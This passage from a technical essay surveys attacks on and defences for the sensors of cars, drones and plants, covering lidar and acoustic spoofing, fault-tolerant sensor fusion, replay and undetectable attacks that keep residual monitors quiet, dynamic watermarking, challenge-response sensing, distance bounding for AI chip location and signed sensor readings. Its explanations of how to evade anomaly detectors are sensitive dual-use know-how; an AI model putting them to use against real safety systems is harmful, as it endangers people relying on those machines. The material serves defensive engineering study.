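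Small motion-sensor errors accumulate quickly in the state estimate. A false acceleration of 0.1 m/s² produces a speed error of 1 m/s and a position error of 5 m after 10 seconds. A false rotation of 1 degree per second makes a drone's estimated tilt wrong by 10 degrees in the same time, unless another sensor corrects it. When the drone then tries to level itself, it instead tilts by 10 degrees and accelerates sideways at about 1.7 m/s². The checker could wrongly approve a flight path next to a wall or wrongly refuse one in open air, depending on the direction of the error.

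According to Zhang and colleagues, sound has disturbed the motion sensing of vehicles and drones in published experiments, but the source has to be close and well aimed. Background noise and how the sensor is mounted also affect the result. Laser pulses can make a gyroscope vibrate too, though so far only in the laboratory.

Soft mountings and enclosures reduce the sound that reaches the moving mass inside a motion sensor. An electronic filter can remove fast vibrations, but only if it acts before sampling, because afterwards the false signal looks like real movement. Some flight controllers, such as the Pixhawk, carry several motion sensors with different resonant frequencies, so one tone does not affect them all equally and an attacker has to use several at once.

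Sound can also shake a camera's stabiliser and blur the image. One attack in the survey combines this with a printed patch that has no effect until the image blurs, so testing the patch alone would not reveal the attack.

### When the attacker knows the defence

A defence that stops existing attacks may fail against one designed to defeat it. In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, the XT32's fingerprint prevented every simulated crash. Two years later, *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks* attacked the same lidar model with the faster stream and removed 96% of the points in the target area. In an outdoor test, a parked car 12 m away disappeared from 98% of scans over 15 seconds.

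A more complex fingerprint would help, but eye safety limits the total laser power. If the lidar sends N pulses for each measurement, each pulse may have only 1/N of the power, which reduces the range by a factor of about √N, so four pulses would halve it. Random timing does not reduce the range and makes it very hard to inject a chosen shape, so it is the better-supported defence against phantoms. It resembles active probing, in which a sensor sends a signal that an attacker cannot predict.

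Comparing data from different kinds of sensors makes many attacks harder, since an object missing from the lidar data may still be visible to the camera. How much harder is mostly unknown, because researchers had tested only 4 of 59 attacks on object detection or localisation against systems that combine sensors, as Zhang and colleagues found. Some attacks are designed to deceive such systems, for example with a specially shaped object that both camera and lidar miss. Xie and colleagues also designed their umbrella pattern to pass checks for inconsistencies between successive images.

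The rule for combining sensors also determines which error is easier to cause. If a car brakes whenever either the lidar or the camera reports an obstacle, an attacker must deceive both sensors to hide a real obstacle but only one to create a phantom. If the car brakes only when both report an obstacle, the attacker must deceive both to create a phantom but only one to hide a real obstacle.

Perception networks have the same trade-off. Networks that Sato and colleagues trained on the public nuScenes dataset recognised a car from as few as ten points. This helped them find cars that an attack had mostly erased, but they also detected a phantom car in every test, even with random timing. Apollo's network detected only 10% of the phantoms on average but lost real cars more easily.

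A checker can avoid some false approvals by treating space as free only when there is evidence that it is free. Suppose an attacker moves the lidar points from a pedestrian 20 m away to random distances between 0 and 150 m. About 13 of every 100 false points would be closer than 20 m. A checker that required every beam to reach beyond 20 m would reject a command to drive on, even though the perception system detected no pedestrian. Rain and dust also produce stray points nearby, so this rule would cause many false rejections, and filtering out such points could remove the evidence of the attack.

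Recognising scrambled data is easier than recovering the scene from it. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues expect that a measure of randomness could expose the attack, which is enough for a refusal, but the car needs the lost information to keep driving. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) argues that the finished points no longer contain that information and tries to rebuild the scene from the full waveform, the raw light signal that the lidar recorded over time.

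Requiring evidence of free space does not help against a well-placed mirror. The mirror redirects lidar beams to real, distant surfaces, and the returns from those surfaces make the path look clear through the mirror and whatever stands behind it.

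## How many lying sensors an estimator can tolerate

A mirror that hides an obstacle from a car's lidar may not hide it from the car's radar. A machine with several sensors can compare their readings and discard one that disagrees with the rest. Whether the resulting state premise is true depends on how many sensors can be wrong at once and whether the same cause can make them wrong together.

### Marzullo's interval fusion

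Suppose three sensors measure the gap to an obstacle, and each reports an interval that contains the true gap if the sensor is working. The readings are [28, 32], [29, 33] and [10, 12] m. No value lies in all three intervals, so at least one sensor is wrong. If only one is wrong, the true gap lies in at least two of the intervals, so it must be in [29, 32] m.

Marzullo (1990), in *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors*, turned this reasoning into an algorithm. Let n be the number of sensors and f the largest number that may be wrong. A value in fewer than n − f of the sensors' intervals cannot be the true one, because more than f sensors would have to be wrong. The algorithm finds the smallest and largest values that lie in at least n − f intervals and returns the range between them. This is a looser form of set intersection that tolerates up to f false readings.

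The result contains the true value if all the readings refer to the same moment and no more than f sensors are wrong. The algorithm cannot check the second condition. If one sensor correctly reports [28, 32] and the other two both wrongly report [45, 47], it returns [45, 47]. Marzullo's test for faulty sensors flags every interval that does not overlap the result, so it would flag the only working sensor. The car from the braking example could then get approval to drive at 26 m/s with an obstacle about 30 m away, although it needs almost 45 m to stop from that speed.

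If the designer sets f to 2 instead, every value in at least one interval remains possible, so the result is [28, 47], which contains the true gap. But with f = 2, the first three readings give [10, 33], and a checker that assumes the worst case would have to brake because of one broken sensor.

Even with a single fault, the algorithm cannot always identify the faulty sensor. If the readings are [26, 30], [29, 33] and [32, 36], the first and last cannot both be right, but either could be the wrong one. The algorithm returns [29, 33].

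A faulty sensor can also do harm by reporting a very wide interval. If the third reading is [0, 100], the result is [28, 33], which is wider than either of the correct readings. Marzullo proves that the result is no wider than the widest correct reading if n is more than 3f, so one fault requires four sensors. In a ten-sensor simulation in *Optimal Fault-Tolerant Data Fusion in Sensor Networks* (2022), his algorithm performed well as long as at most a third of the sensors were faulty.

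### Different sensors and repeated readings

Marzullo's algorithm compares sensors that measure the same quantity. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, studied sensors that measure different parts of the state over several moments. Their model is

xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ and yₜ = Cxₜ + eₜ,

where x is the state and y contains the readings. The error e is zero for every honest sensor, but an attacker can give it any value for up to q of the others. The estimator knows A, C and q, but not which sensors the attacker controls.

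Fawzi and colleagues proved that an estimator can recover the state exactly when up to q sensors lie if and only if the readings would still determine the state no matter which 2q sensors are removed. Equivalently, for every nonzero difference z between two states, more than 2q sensors must have a nonzero entry in at least one of Cz, CAz, CA²z and so on.

To see where the 2q comes from, let q = 1 and suppose only two sensors read differently in state a than in state b. The first sensor's readings fit a and the second's fit b. Either the machine is in state a and the second sensor is false, or it is in state b and the first is false. The data are the same in both cases, so no algorithm can tell them apart. If a third sensor also reads differently in the two states, only one of the states is compatible with a single false sensor.

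For example, suppose a car moving at constant speed has two position sensors and a speedometer. One position sensor reads 100 m and the other reads 105 m, and both show the car moving at 10 m/s. The speedometer reading matches that speed but doesn't show which position is right, so these three sensors are not enough to correct one false reading. Replacing the speedometer with a third position sensor would be enough, because the speed can also be calculated from two successive readings of a single position sensor.

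The number of false sensors an estimator can correct is always less than half of the total. Fawzi and colleagues show that almost all pairs of matrices A and C reach this maximum, so an estimator with five sensors can correct two false ones. But "almost all" refers to matrices with arbitrary entries, and real sensors, like the speedometer in the example, often don't respond to some state variables.

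Detecting a false reading takes fewer sensors than correcting it. *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo, 2012) proves that a monitor can identify any k compromised components only if it can detect any 2k. The car with two position sensors and a speedometer can detect one false sensor but can't always correct its reading. Detection may be enough for a checker, which can reject the command or treat both positions as possible.

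### The cost of finding the false sensors

Finding how many lying sensors a system can tolerate may require a separate matrix calculation for every subset of its sensors, which is about a million calculations for 20 sensors and a trillion for 40. Engineers can do these calculations once, before the machine runs.

The estimator has to solve a similar problem during operation. The best possible estimator looks for the smallest set of false sensors that would explain the readings. This problem is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. Trying every combination is feasible for a car with five position sensors, but not for a power grid with hundreds of sensors.

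Fawzi and colleagues therefore also study an estimator that minimises the total size of the discrepancies instead of the number of false sensors. This estimator can be computed efficiently, but it may tolerate fewer false sensors. Suppose three sensors should report x, x and 3x. The true value of x is 1, but the third sensor falsely reports 0. With x = 1, one sensor is off by 3. With x = 0, two sensors are off by 1 each, for a total of 2. The faster estimator therefore returns x = 0, although minimising the number of false sensors gives the correct x = 1.

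Both methods also assume that the attacker keeps to the same sensors. Fawzi and colleagues consider this realistic if taking over a sensor takes much longer than computing an estimate. Marzullo allows sensors to fail and recover, but at most f different ones may fail while the algorithm collects its readings.

### What noise changes

The theorem by Fawzi and colleagues assumes that uncorrupted sensors have no noise. With noise, exact recovery is impossible, and a small false component can look like ordinary measurement error. *Secure State Estimation* (2015) addresses which guarantees are still possible with noise.

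*A Secure Sensor Fusion Framework for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2021) describes a method for estimating a distance from N noisy sensors, up to q of which give false readings. The method averages the readings in every group of N − q sensors and chooses the group whose readings lie closest to their average. If N is greater than 2q, every such group contains at least one honest sensor.

Suppose honest sensors are off by at most 2 m. In a group with only honest sensors, the average is within 2 m of the truth, so each reading is within 4 m of the average. The chosen group's readings are at least as close to their average, and at least one comes from an honest sensor. That reading is within 4 m of the group's average and within 2 m of the truth, so the average is off by at most 6 m. The method can choose a group without using the 2 m noise limit, but a checker needs the limit to calculate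 this error bound.

When measurements are noisy, it also matters how precisely a sensor determines the state. If two position readings half a second apart can each be off by 1.5 m, the speed calculated from them can be off by 6 m/s. A position sensor that satisfies the 2q condition in theory may therefore be of little help against a false speed.

### The residual test

A machine with too few sensors for a vote can still compare each reading with the value it predicted. The residual is r = y − Cx̂, where x̂ is the predicted state. The monitor raises an alarm when the size of the residual exceeds a threshold.

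The threshold is a compromise between false alarms and missed attacks. If the residuals normally follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 m, a threshold of 3 m causes a false alarm for 0.27% of readings, or one every 37 seconds at ten readings per second. A threshold of 5 m reduces this to about one every two days, but lets an attacker shift a reading by several metres without setting off the alarm.

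Small residuals can add up to a large error in the estimate. Consider a parked car whose estimator moves its position estimate by a fifth of each residual. An attacker makes every reading 2 m larger than the current estimate. The residual never reaches the 3 m threshold, but the estimate moves by 0.4 m per reading and is 40 m off after 100 readings, which take ten seconds. A monitor that averages the residuals over time would catch this attack, since errors from an uncompromised sensor would mostly cancel out.

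### Attacks that leave the residuals normal

Some attacks produce no unusual residuals, however long the monitor runs. Pasqualetti and colleagues show that an attack is undetectable if the readings match those of an undisturbed machine that started in a different state.

This is most dangerous if the machine is unstable, meaning that small deviations grow unless the controller corrects them. Let x be the tilt of a self-balancing vehicle, with

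xₖ₊₁ = axₖ + uₖ,

where u is the controller's correction and a is greater than 1. An attacker who controls the tilt sensor subtracts δaᵏ from each reading, where δ is a tiny angle. The sensor then reports zₖ = xₖ − δaᵏ instead of xₖ, and the false tilt follows

zₖ₊₁ = azₖ + uₖ.

This equation matches the monitor's model exactly. The controller keeps the false tilt z near zero while the true tilt grows with δaᵏ. If deviations double every half second, an initial 0.01 degrees becomes about 10 degrees in five seconds. The only irregularity is the first shift of 0.01 degrees, which is too small to distinguish from the noise.

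The attack works only if the machine has an unstable motion and the attacker controls every sensor that responds to it. A second tilt sensor outside the attacker's control would expose the attack. Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli analysed attacks of this kind, and Pasqualetti and colleagues describe them as hiding an unstable mode from the sensors. If a = 1, the false component stays constant, like the 5 m offset in the braking example. If a lies between 0 and 1, the false component fades, so this attack can do less lasting harm.

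An attacker who can also influence the physical process has more options. Pasqualetti and colleagues designed undetectable attacks that, in simulation, destabilised a small power grid and stole water from a reservoir. They assumed the attacker knows the system perfectly, so their results describe the worst case.

They also proved that adding a secret test signal, called a watermark, to the commands does not help against such attackers. In a linear system the effects of separate inputs add up, so the readings still contain the correct response to the watermark along with the attacker's addition. A watermark can, however, expose an attacker who replays old sensor data.

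One countermeasure is to change the system the attacker has to imitate. *Zero Dynamics Attack Detection and Isolation in Cyber-Physical Systems with Event-triggered Communication* (2025) uses auxiliary systems to detect attacks that produce no visible change in the original readings.

The attack on the tilt sensor works by subtraction because the equation is linear. Against a nonlinear machine, an attacker would generally have to simulate a false run and supply the readings it would produce. If the machine steers by camera, the attacker would have to produce convincing images from a false viewpoint, unless they can alter the numbers that the perception system extracts from the images.

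### When sensors fail together

All of these guarantees depend on a limit on the number of false sensors, which engineers often justify by assuming that sensors fail independently. Suppose each of three sensors fails on one flight in 10,000. If the failures are independent, two or more sensors fail on about three flights in 100 million. But if one in 20 of each sensor's failures has a cause that disables all three, they fail together on five flights in a million, more than 150 times as often. Adding more sensors of the same kind does not reduce the rate of these shared failures.

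An Airbus A320 crashed after two of its three angle-of-attack sensors failed in this way. These sensors measure the angle at which the air meets the aircraft, and a wing stalls if the angle becomes too large. The aircraft was on XL Airways Germany flight 888T, a check flight before its return to its owner, when it crashed into the sea off the south coast of France on 27 November 2008, killing all seven people on board, according to *Information Sheet I*, a summary by the French accident investigators (BEA).

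Albright's *Case Study Airbus A320-232 D-AXLA* reproduces the BEA's findings. Three days before the flight, while the aircraft was at an airport for painting, workers rinsed it with water without covering the sensors. Water entered sensors 1 and 2 and froze at cruising altitude. Both stuck within about two minutes, at 4.2 and 3.8 degrees. These angles were normal for cruise, so the readings were plausible at that moment. The aircraft's monitoring system gave no warning because the two sensors had stopped almost simultaneously and at almost the same angle.

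The crew later tested the system that prevents stalls by slowing down at about 3,000 feet and waiting for it to intervene. It did not, because the blocked sensors were still reading the cruise angle. The stall warning sounded at 99 knots, at about the right angle, which indicates that sensor 3 was working. The crew applied full thrust, but the tail stabiliser had moved to its full nose-up position during the deceleration, and they lost control. The BEA also found that the crew had improvised the test at too low an altitude and had no specific training for such flights.

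Marzullo's algorithm would not have helped if it allowed for only one fault. If each sensor were accurate to half a degree, sensors 1 and 2 would give the intervals [3.7, 4.7] and [3.3, 4.3]. During the stall, the algorithm would return their overlap, [3.7, 4.3], and classify sensor 3 as faulty.

In 2014, a flight computer on an Airbus A321 bound for Munich rejected a correct sensor because the other two agreed. Aviation Safety Network's *Wikibase Occurrence # 171411* reports that those two froze during the climb and showed 4.5 degrees, above the limit of 4.2 degrees for the aircraft's speed. The stall protection then lowered the nose, although there was no danger of a stall.

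The crew stopped the protection by switching off the unit that supplied data from one of the frozen sensors. As *A321, en-route, near Pamplona Spain, 2014* explains, the computer had already rejected the unit connected to the correct sensor, so losing a second unit put the controls into a mode without the protection. A 2016 rule from the US Department of Transportation required A320-family aircraft to get flight computers that better detect blocked sensors, including several blocked at once.

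Comparing the readings with other kinds of data can reveal such a fault even if the frozen sensors agree. On flight 888T, one computer calculated the aircraft's weight from the angle of attack, and another from the take-off weight and the fuel used. The results differed enough to trigger a message to check the weight, but the crew did not notice the message.

A designer should therefore group together sensors that a single cause could make false, and count each group as one sensor. Ten satellite receivers count as one sensor against spoofing, because one false signal can make them all wrong. A car that also has wheel sensors and a lidar that finds its position on a map has three groups. It can detect a false satellite position by comparing it with the lidar's position but, like the car with two position sensors and a speedometer, it cannot always tell which is wrong.

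Marzullo suggests another source of evidence, which he calls a model sensor. For a train, it calculates the position from the known starting point and the commands sent since then. False signals from outside cannot directly alter this calculation, but it becomes less precise as the train travels and is wrong if the train does not respond to commands as expected.

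## Testing sensors with secret signals and challenges

Voting among sensors and checking residuals both fail if an attacker controls every sensor and supplies readings that look normal. The easiest way to get such readings is to record them from the machine itself. Satchidanandan and Kumar (2016), in *Dynamic Watermarking*, recount how Stuxnet, the malware that attacked uranium centrifuges in Iran, recorded 21 seconds of sensor values before each attack, then replayed them in a loop while the centrifuges spun too fast and broke apart. Engineers can detect a recording by giving the machine small pushes that the attacker cannot predict and checking whether the readings respond.

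### Why a recording passes the residual test

Each residual is the difference between a reading and a prediction based on earlier readings. When a replay begins, the estimator still predicts from the machine's real state, so the first residuals may be unusual. Each false reading then moves the estimate towards the recorded state. Soon the estimate, commands and residuals all match those from when the attacker made the recording.

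Liu, Mo and Johansson, in *Active Detection against Replay Attack*, give the exact condition for a linear machine with a Kalman filter. Each step multiplies the difference between the present estimate and the one from the time of the recording by the matrix

𝒜 = (A + BL)(I − KC).

A and B describe how the state and the command affect the next state, and C describes how the sensors respond to the state. L turns the estimate into a command, and K determines how strongly a reading corrects the estimate. If 𝒜 is stable, the difference shrinks toward zero and the detection rate falls to the false alarm rate. With one state variable and 𝒜 = 0.5, less than a thousandth of the difference remains after ten readings. If 𝒜 is unstable, the difference grows until the test detects the replay. The attacker needs access to the sensor data but doesn't need to know how the machine works.

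### Mo and Sinopoli's watermark

In 2009, Mo and Sinopoli proposed adding a watermark, a small random signal, to every command. The controller draws the watermark's secret values from a bell curve with mean zero, and the estimator includes their effect in its predictions. Live readings show the same effect, while a recording shows the effect of an old watermark.

The detector squares the residuals, scales them by their normal variance and adds them up over a window of time. In normal operation, each set of readings from m sensors adds m to the sum on average. During a replay, it adds

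m + 2 tr(Cᵀ𝒫⁻¹CU), where U = 𝒜U𝒜ᵀ + BQBᵀ.

Here tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, 𝒫 is the normal covariance of the residuals, Q is the covariance of the watermark, and U describes how the watermark's effect builds up. For one sensor with 𝒜 = 0.5, a watermark variance of 0.1 and all other quantities equal to 1, the average rises from 1 to about 1.27.

The watermark also disturbs the machine when nobody is attacking it. Control engineers often measure performance by a weighted sum of squared deviations and squared commands. The watermark's addition to this sum and the detection term are both proportional to Q, so doubling the watermark's variance doubles them. Designers can still choose which actuators to push. Liu, Mo and Johansson report that, for a given addition to the sum, the best watermark always pushes the actuators in a single fixed combination.

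A watermark can also help tell a broken sensor from an attack. Simulations in *A Bernoulli-Gaussian Physical Watermark for Detecting Integrity Attacks in Control Systems* (2017) compared a sum-of-squares detector with one that measures how well the readings correlate with the watermark. A sensor fault set off only the first, because the faulty sensor still responded to the watermark.

### Satchidanandan and Kumar's two tests

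An attacker who knows the machine's model and control rule doesn't need a recording. The attacker can simulate the machine with its own random disturbances and report the simulated readings. Without a watermark, no test can distinguish these readings from real ones. Satchidanandan and Kumar worked out how far such an attacker can distort the readings if the actuator adds a watermark.

In a simple version of their model, the state follows

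xₖ₊₁ = axₖ + gₖ + eₖ + wₖ,

where g is the ordinary command, e the watermark and w a random disturbance. The sensor reports zₖ, which may differ from xₖ. The actuator calculates rₖ = zₖ₊₁ − azₖ − gₖ, the part of the reported change that the ordinary command does not explain. If the readings are true, r equals e + w, and the data should pass two tests:

1. The average of (r − e)² approaches the variance of w.
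2. The average of r² approaches the variance of w plus the variance of e.

Suppose these variances are 1 for the disturbance and 0.1 for the watermark. In a replay, r contains an old watermark and an old disturbance. Its square averages 1.1, which passes the second test, but (r − e)² averages 1.2 instead of 1, which fails the first. Simulated data also fail if r is independent of the watermark, because r would need a variance of 0.9 to pass the first test and 1.1 to pass the second.

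Let v be the distortion the attacker adds, so that r − e = w + v. Satchidanandan and Kumar prove that if the data pass both tests in the long run, the average of v² is zero. The first test requires the average of v² + 2vw to be zero, so any distortion has to cancel part of the real disturbance. The attacker can observe only the sum e + w, not w alone, and the best guess of w is a fixed fraction of that sum. A distortion that correlates with w therefore also correlates with e, which the two tests together rule out.

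The theorem assumes an honest actuator, a known linear model, a secure network and disturbances that follow a bell curve. For other disturbances, Satchidanandan and Kumar's proof requires the watermark to have the same distribution as the disturbance, which doubles the variance of the random pushes on the machine.

### False readings that respond correctly

An average of zero over infinite time still permits a false reading that lasts a few seconds. Nor is v the same thing as the error in the reading. The error d = z − x follows

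dₖ₊₁ = adₖ + vₖ.

Once the attacker stops adding to the error, it fades, persists or grows depending on a, like the false component in the attack on the tilt sensor. For a car's position, a = 1, so the error persists. A radar that always overstates the gap by 5 m therefore passes both tests, because the reported gap responds correctly to every small push on the brakes.

For the same reason, a watermark does not reveal most changes to the physical scene. If a late echo adds 5 m to every range reading, the readings still change with the real gap. If a perception system overlooks a low trailer and measures the distance to the lorry beyond it, that distance also changes as the car brakes. Passing the test is evidence that the readings depend on what the machine is doing now, but they may still be wrong by a constant amount or describe the wrong object.

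An attacker who learns the watermark can include its effect in a simulation and pass every test. Satchidanandan and Kumar therefore have the actuator generate the watermark without disclosing its values. If a central controller adds it instead, the watermarked command travels over the network, where an attacker may read it. *Revisiting a Watermark Based Detection Scheme to Handle Cyber Physical Attacks* finds that Mo and Sinopoli's scheme detects attackers who only eavesdrop but misses those who also infer the machine's model.

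Some schemes put the watermark on the sensor readings, so it doesn't disturb the machine or degrade control performance. The sensor scrambles each value with a secret filter, and the controller restores it. This protects only the path from the sensor to the controller. If an attacker deceives the sensor itself, the sensor scrambles the false value and the controller restores it as usual.

### How many samples a test needs

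The two tests describe what happens over infinite time, but a real machine needs an answer sooner. The simplest finite test averages the product of e and r. With the same variances as before, the average is 0.1 if the readings are live and 0 if they are a recording. A single product fluctuates around its average with a standard deviation of about √(0.1 × 1.1) = 0.33. Averaging N products divides this by √N, so separating the two cases by five standard deviations takes

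N = 25 × 0.11 / 0.1² = 275 samples,

or about 27 s at ten readings per second.

If the monitor sets its threshold halfway, at 0.05, it misclassifies slightly less than 1% of windows, whether the readings are live or replayed. A machine not under attack would have about one false alarm an hour. The watermark also raises the mean square of the machine's deviations by 10%.

A stronger watermark shortens the test. If its variance equals that of the disturbance, 50 samples (5 s) are enough, but the mean square of the deviations doubles. Even an extremely strong watermark would not bring this test below 25 samples.

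### Trials on vehicles and machines

Porter and colleagues tried the method on a one-tenth scale rover that drove around a 38.8 m track at up to 1.8 m/s (*Detecting Deception Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles via Linear Time-Varying Dynamic Watermarking*, 2020). They used tests for machines whose response changes along the route, which they had derived in *Detecting Generalized Replay Attacks via Time-Varying Dynamic Watermarking* (2019). The 2020 version also allows for a watermark that takes several steps to reach the readings. For example, a push on the steering changes the rover's heading before its position.

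After 15 seconds, Porter and colleagues replaced the live readings with those from an earlier lap, blending one into the other over 0.15 s to avoid a jump. The test statistic rose above its threshold and stayed there in the 20 attacked runs. They describe detection as quick but give no delay in seconds. The watermark was noticeable, with standard deviations of 0.14 m/s in the commanded speed and 4 degrees in the steering angle. The researchers set the threshold for a false alarm rate of 0.2%, which at ten tests per second would mean a false alarm about every 50 seconds, far too often if each alarm triggers emergency braking.

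*Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (Parameshwaran, Aftabi and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to cameras. In its simulation, a robot arm reaches for a target while avoiding a moving human arm. Nobody can write down equations for how a whole image responds to a command, so a neural network learns to predict a compressed description of the next images. A second network adjusts the strength of the watermark while the robot works.

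The system detected the replayed video in 29 of 30 attacked runs, with a median delay of 1.23 s. In the remaining run, it had already raised the alarm before the attack. Without a watermark, it detected none of the replays. It raised a false alarm in six of 30 runs without an attack. In a separate test of the fallback, which stops the robot arm using trusted measurements of the arm's own movement, the robot never came within 3 cm of the human arm. Without the fallback, it did so in 20 of 30 runs. Parameshwaran and colleagues state that these results are not a formal safety guarantee.

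A watermark can also show which machine a sensor is measuring. *A Dynamic Watermarking Technique for Matching Communication Addresses with Cars* (2025) reports a field test with two real cars. A self-driving car added a watermark to its brake commands and sent the values to a roadside unit. The unit compared them with a traffic radar's speed measurements of both cars and correctly identified the self-driving one.

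### Detection delay and the control cycle

The checker in the braking example must decide on a command every 0.1 s, while the watermark test in the scalar example covers the past 27 s. If an attack began one second ago, only ten of the test's 275 samples are false. They lower the expected average from 0.1 to about 0.096, and ordinary fluctuations are five times larger than that. The test can therefore pass while the certificate relies on a false reading.

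A stronger watermark cannot reasonably solve this. With an alarm threshold of three standard deviations, the watermark would have to be about 17 times as large as the normal disturbances to catch nine out of ten replays from a single reading. The tenth would pass because its old watermark happened to be similar to the new one.

A designer can instead treat every reading as unconfirmed until the test has had time to react, and allow for the machine's movement in the meantime, as with satellite signals that are confirmed late. Suppose a test were certain to detect any replay within 1.23 s, the median delay for the robot arm. A car at 20 m/s travels almost 25 m in that time, so the gap it needs would grow from 27 m to about 52 m. With a delay of 27 s, the car would need a gap of well over 500 m.

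Slow processes can tolerate the delay. *Time Constant* (2024) reports experiments at SWaT, a water-treatment testbed, in which the watermark was a delay of 5 or 35 seconds in a valve command. A live flow or level sensor has to show the resulting change correspondingly later. The delay must be shorter than the time the plant would need to go from its present safe state to a critical one. If the water in a tank is 20 cm below the overflow level and rises by 1 mm per second, the tank will overflow in 200 seconds, and closing the valve 35 seconds late lets the water rise an extra 3.5 cm.

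### PyCRA and the sampling race

Radar, sonar and lidar emit their own signals, so they can run a secret test without moving the machine. In PyCRA, which Yasser Shoukry and colleagues introduced in 2015, the sensor switches off its emitter at random moments. The receiver should then pick up only background noise. If it still detects a signal, someone else is transmitting.

An attacker can also stop transmitting when the emitter goes silent, but has to notice the silence first. PyCRA looks for the false signal during this delay. To make the silence harder to notice, the sensor can first reduce its signal to near the noise level. *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors* (2016), a longer account of PyCRA, reports that the method reliably detected attacks on magnetic encoders, which measure rotation, and eavesdropping on RFID tags. In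 some cases the encoder could keep working during an attack.

Shin, Son and colleagues (2016), in *Sampling Race*, replied that a fast enough attacker can evade the test. The receiver measures the incoming signal only at intervals. If it takes 100,000 samples per second and the emitter switches off just after one of them, the attacker has almost 10 microseconds to notice and stop before the next. According to *Sampling Race*, the only secret in the scheme is when the emitter changes level. The defender can sample faster, but so can the attacker, and the manufacturer has to pay for faster electronics in every sensor while the attacker needs only one fast device.

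PyCRA suits a checker better than a watermark does because one test takes much less time than a control cycle. If a radar sends 1,000 pulses per second and omits a random tenth of them, each 0.1 s cycle contains about ten tests. The checker could reject a command as soon as one test fails.

Receiving no signal while the sensor's emitter is paused shows that the returning signal depends on the sensor's own emission, but not that it took a direct path. A simple repeater that sends the sensor's pulse back slightly late increases the measured range, and it stops almost as soon as the emitter does. A mirror has no reaction delay, so it also passes the test. An attacker who knows when the pauses will come can stop transmitting in advance. Random pulse timing and pulse fingerprints in lidar have the same limits.

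### Distance bounding

A verifier can also use response time to bound how far away a device is. In distance bounding, the verifier sends an unpredictable number, and the device returns an answer that it can compute only with its secret key. No signal travels faster than light, so a device that answers after time t is at most ct/2 away, where c is the speed of light. The verifier can subtract the device's computing time from t, but only if it knows the shortest time the computation could take. An error of one microsecond changes the bound by 150 m.

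Distance bounding no longer requires specialised radios. In *Timestamps Unchained*, Tschirschnitz, Kirschten and colleagues (2026) built a system that does it on ordinary Wi-Fi hardware. With a clear line of sight, the system could tell whether a device was nearby, with an accuracy of about a metre.

A device can appear farther away by delaying its answer, but it cannot appear closer unless someone nearer to the verifier has its key. Distance bounding can therefore enforce a rule that a machine may work only near a certain station. It cannot prove that a drone is outside a no-fly zone, because a drone inside the zone could answer late. It doesn't help in the braking example either, because the certificate requires a lower limit on the gap and distance bounding gives an upper limit. An ordinary obstacle also cannot answer a challenge.

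### Locating AI chips

AI chips are a better fit because the rule usually concerns where a chip may be. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes methods based on response time as the most promising. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that trusted "landmark" servers in data centres around the world would send challenges to the chips. Satellite signals are easier to fake and often do not reach the inside of a data centre.

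If a chip answers a landmark within 6 milliseconds, it is at most 900 km away. A chip 2,000 km away would need at least 13 milliseconds. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two thirds the speed of light and rarely take the shortest route, so a chip 500 km away may take longer than 6 milliseconds to answer. This method can show which region a chip is in, but not which building.

The method works on existing hardware. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a demonstration with Nvidia's H100 chips, which can prove their identity cryptographically. *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* describes optional Nvidia software that estimates a chip's location from its communication delay with the company's servers.

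The keys are a weak point if the chip's owner is the attacker. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access may be able to extract a chip's key. A cheap computer near the landmark could then answer for a chip on another continent. They propose recognising each chip by small physical differences in its hardware instead, and in small tests they re-identified up to 100% of chips. Even a genuine answer from the right place does not show who is using the chip, because people can rent computing power from anywhere.

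US proposals also do not require the hardware that Tegmark and Omohundro describe, which would not work outside permitted places. The Chip Security Act would require companies to verify where advanced chips are. But it explicitly does not require a kill switch or geofencing, according to *The Chip Security Act* by CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill. So a chip in the wrong country could fail the location test and continue to run.

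## Signed readings from tachographs, meters and cameras

A chip that answers a location challenge proves its identity with a secret key. A sensor can sign its readings with such a key, so that a checker can tell which device produced them. Lorries, nuclear facilities and news cameras already have sensors that do this, and many of these sensors are held by people with a reason to cheat.

### What a signature proves

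A signing sensor holds a private key, and its manufacturer publishes the matching public key. Suppose the radar in the braking example measures a gap of 30 m. It combines this value with its serial number, a message counter and the time, then signs the whole record with the private key. Anyone can check the signature with the public key, and the check fails if even one digit of the record has changed.

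A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed exactly this record. If the key exists only inside the radar, the radar signed it. The counter reveals missing and repeated messages, but the recorded time is only as reliable as the radar's clock. A checker that doesn't trust the clock can send a random number for the radar to include in the record, which proves that the radar signed after the request. A timestamp from a trusted server proves that the record existed by that time, but the record could be much older.

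The signature does not prove that the gap is 30 m, since a spoofed radar signs its false readings too.

### Seismic sensors in the Soviet Union

In the early 1970s Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, was working on seismic stations that would be placed in the Soviet Union to detect violations of a proposed nuclear test ban. The sensors would therefore be hosted by the country suspected of cheating. According to Gustavus Simmons's *A Natural Taxonomy for Digital Information Authentication Schemes*, the Soviet side had to be able to read every message, since the United States could otherwise have used the stations to send out other information. It also had to be unable to forge a message that the Americans would accept.

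In 1972 Simmons and two colleagues found a compromise. The station sent its data in readable form and added a short code computed with a secret key. Simmons compares the method to one that the US Federal Reserve used for electronic transfers. It divides the data into blocks m₁, m₂ and so on, and encrypts them in a chain:

cᵢ = E(mᵢ ⊕ cᵢ₋₁).

Here E is encryption with the secret key, ⊕ combines two strings of bits, and c₀ is a secret starting value. The last result depends on every bit of the data and serves as the code, which engineers now call a message authentication code. A guess at a 64-bit code succeeds about once in 18 quintillion attempts.

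The host could not check the code without the key, so it might suspect that the code contained a hidden message. The Americans would therefore hand over each key after the transmission, much as Galileo's OSNMA releases its keys after a delay.

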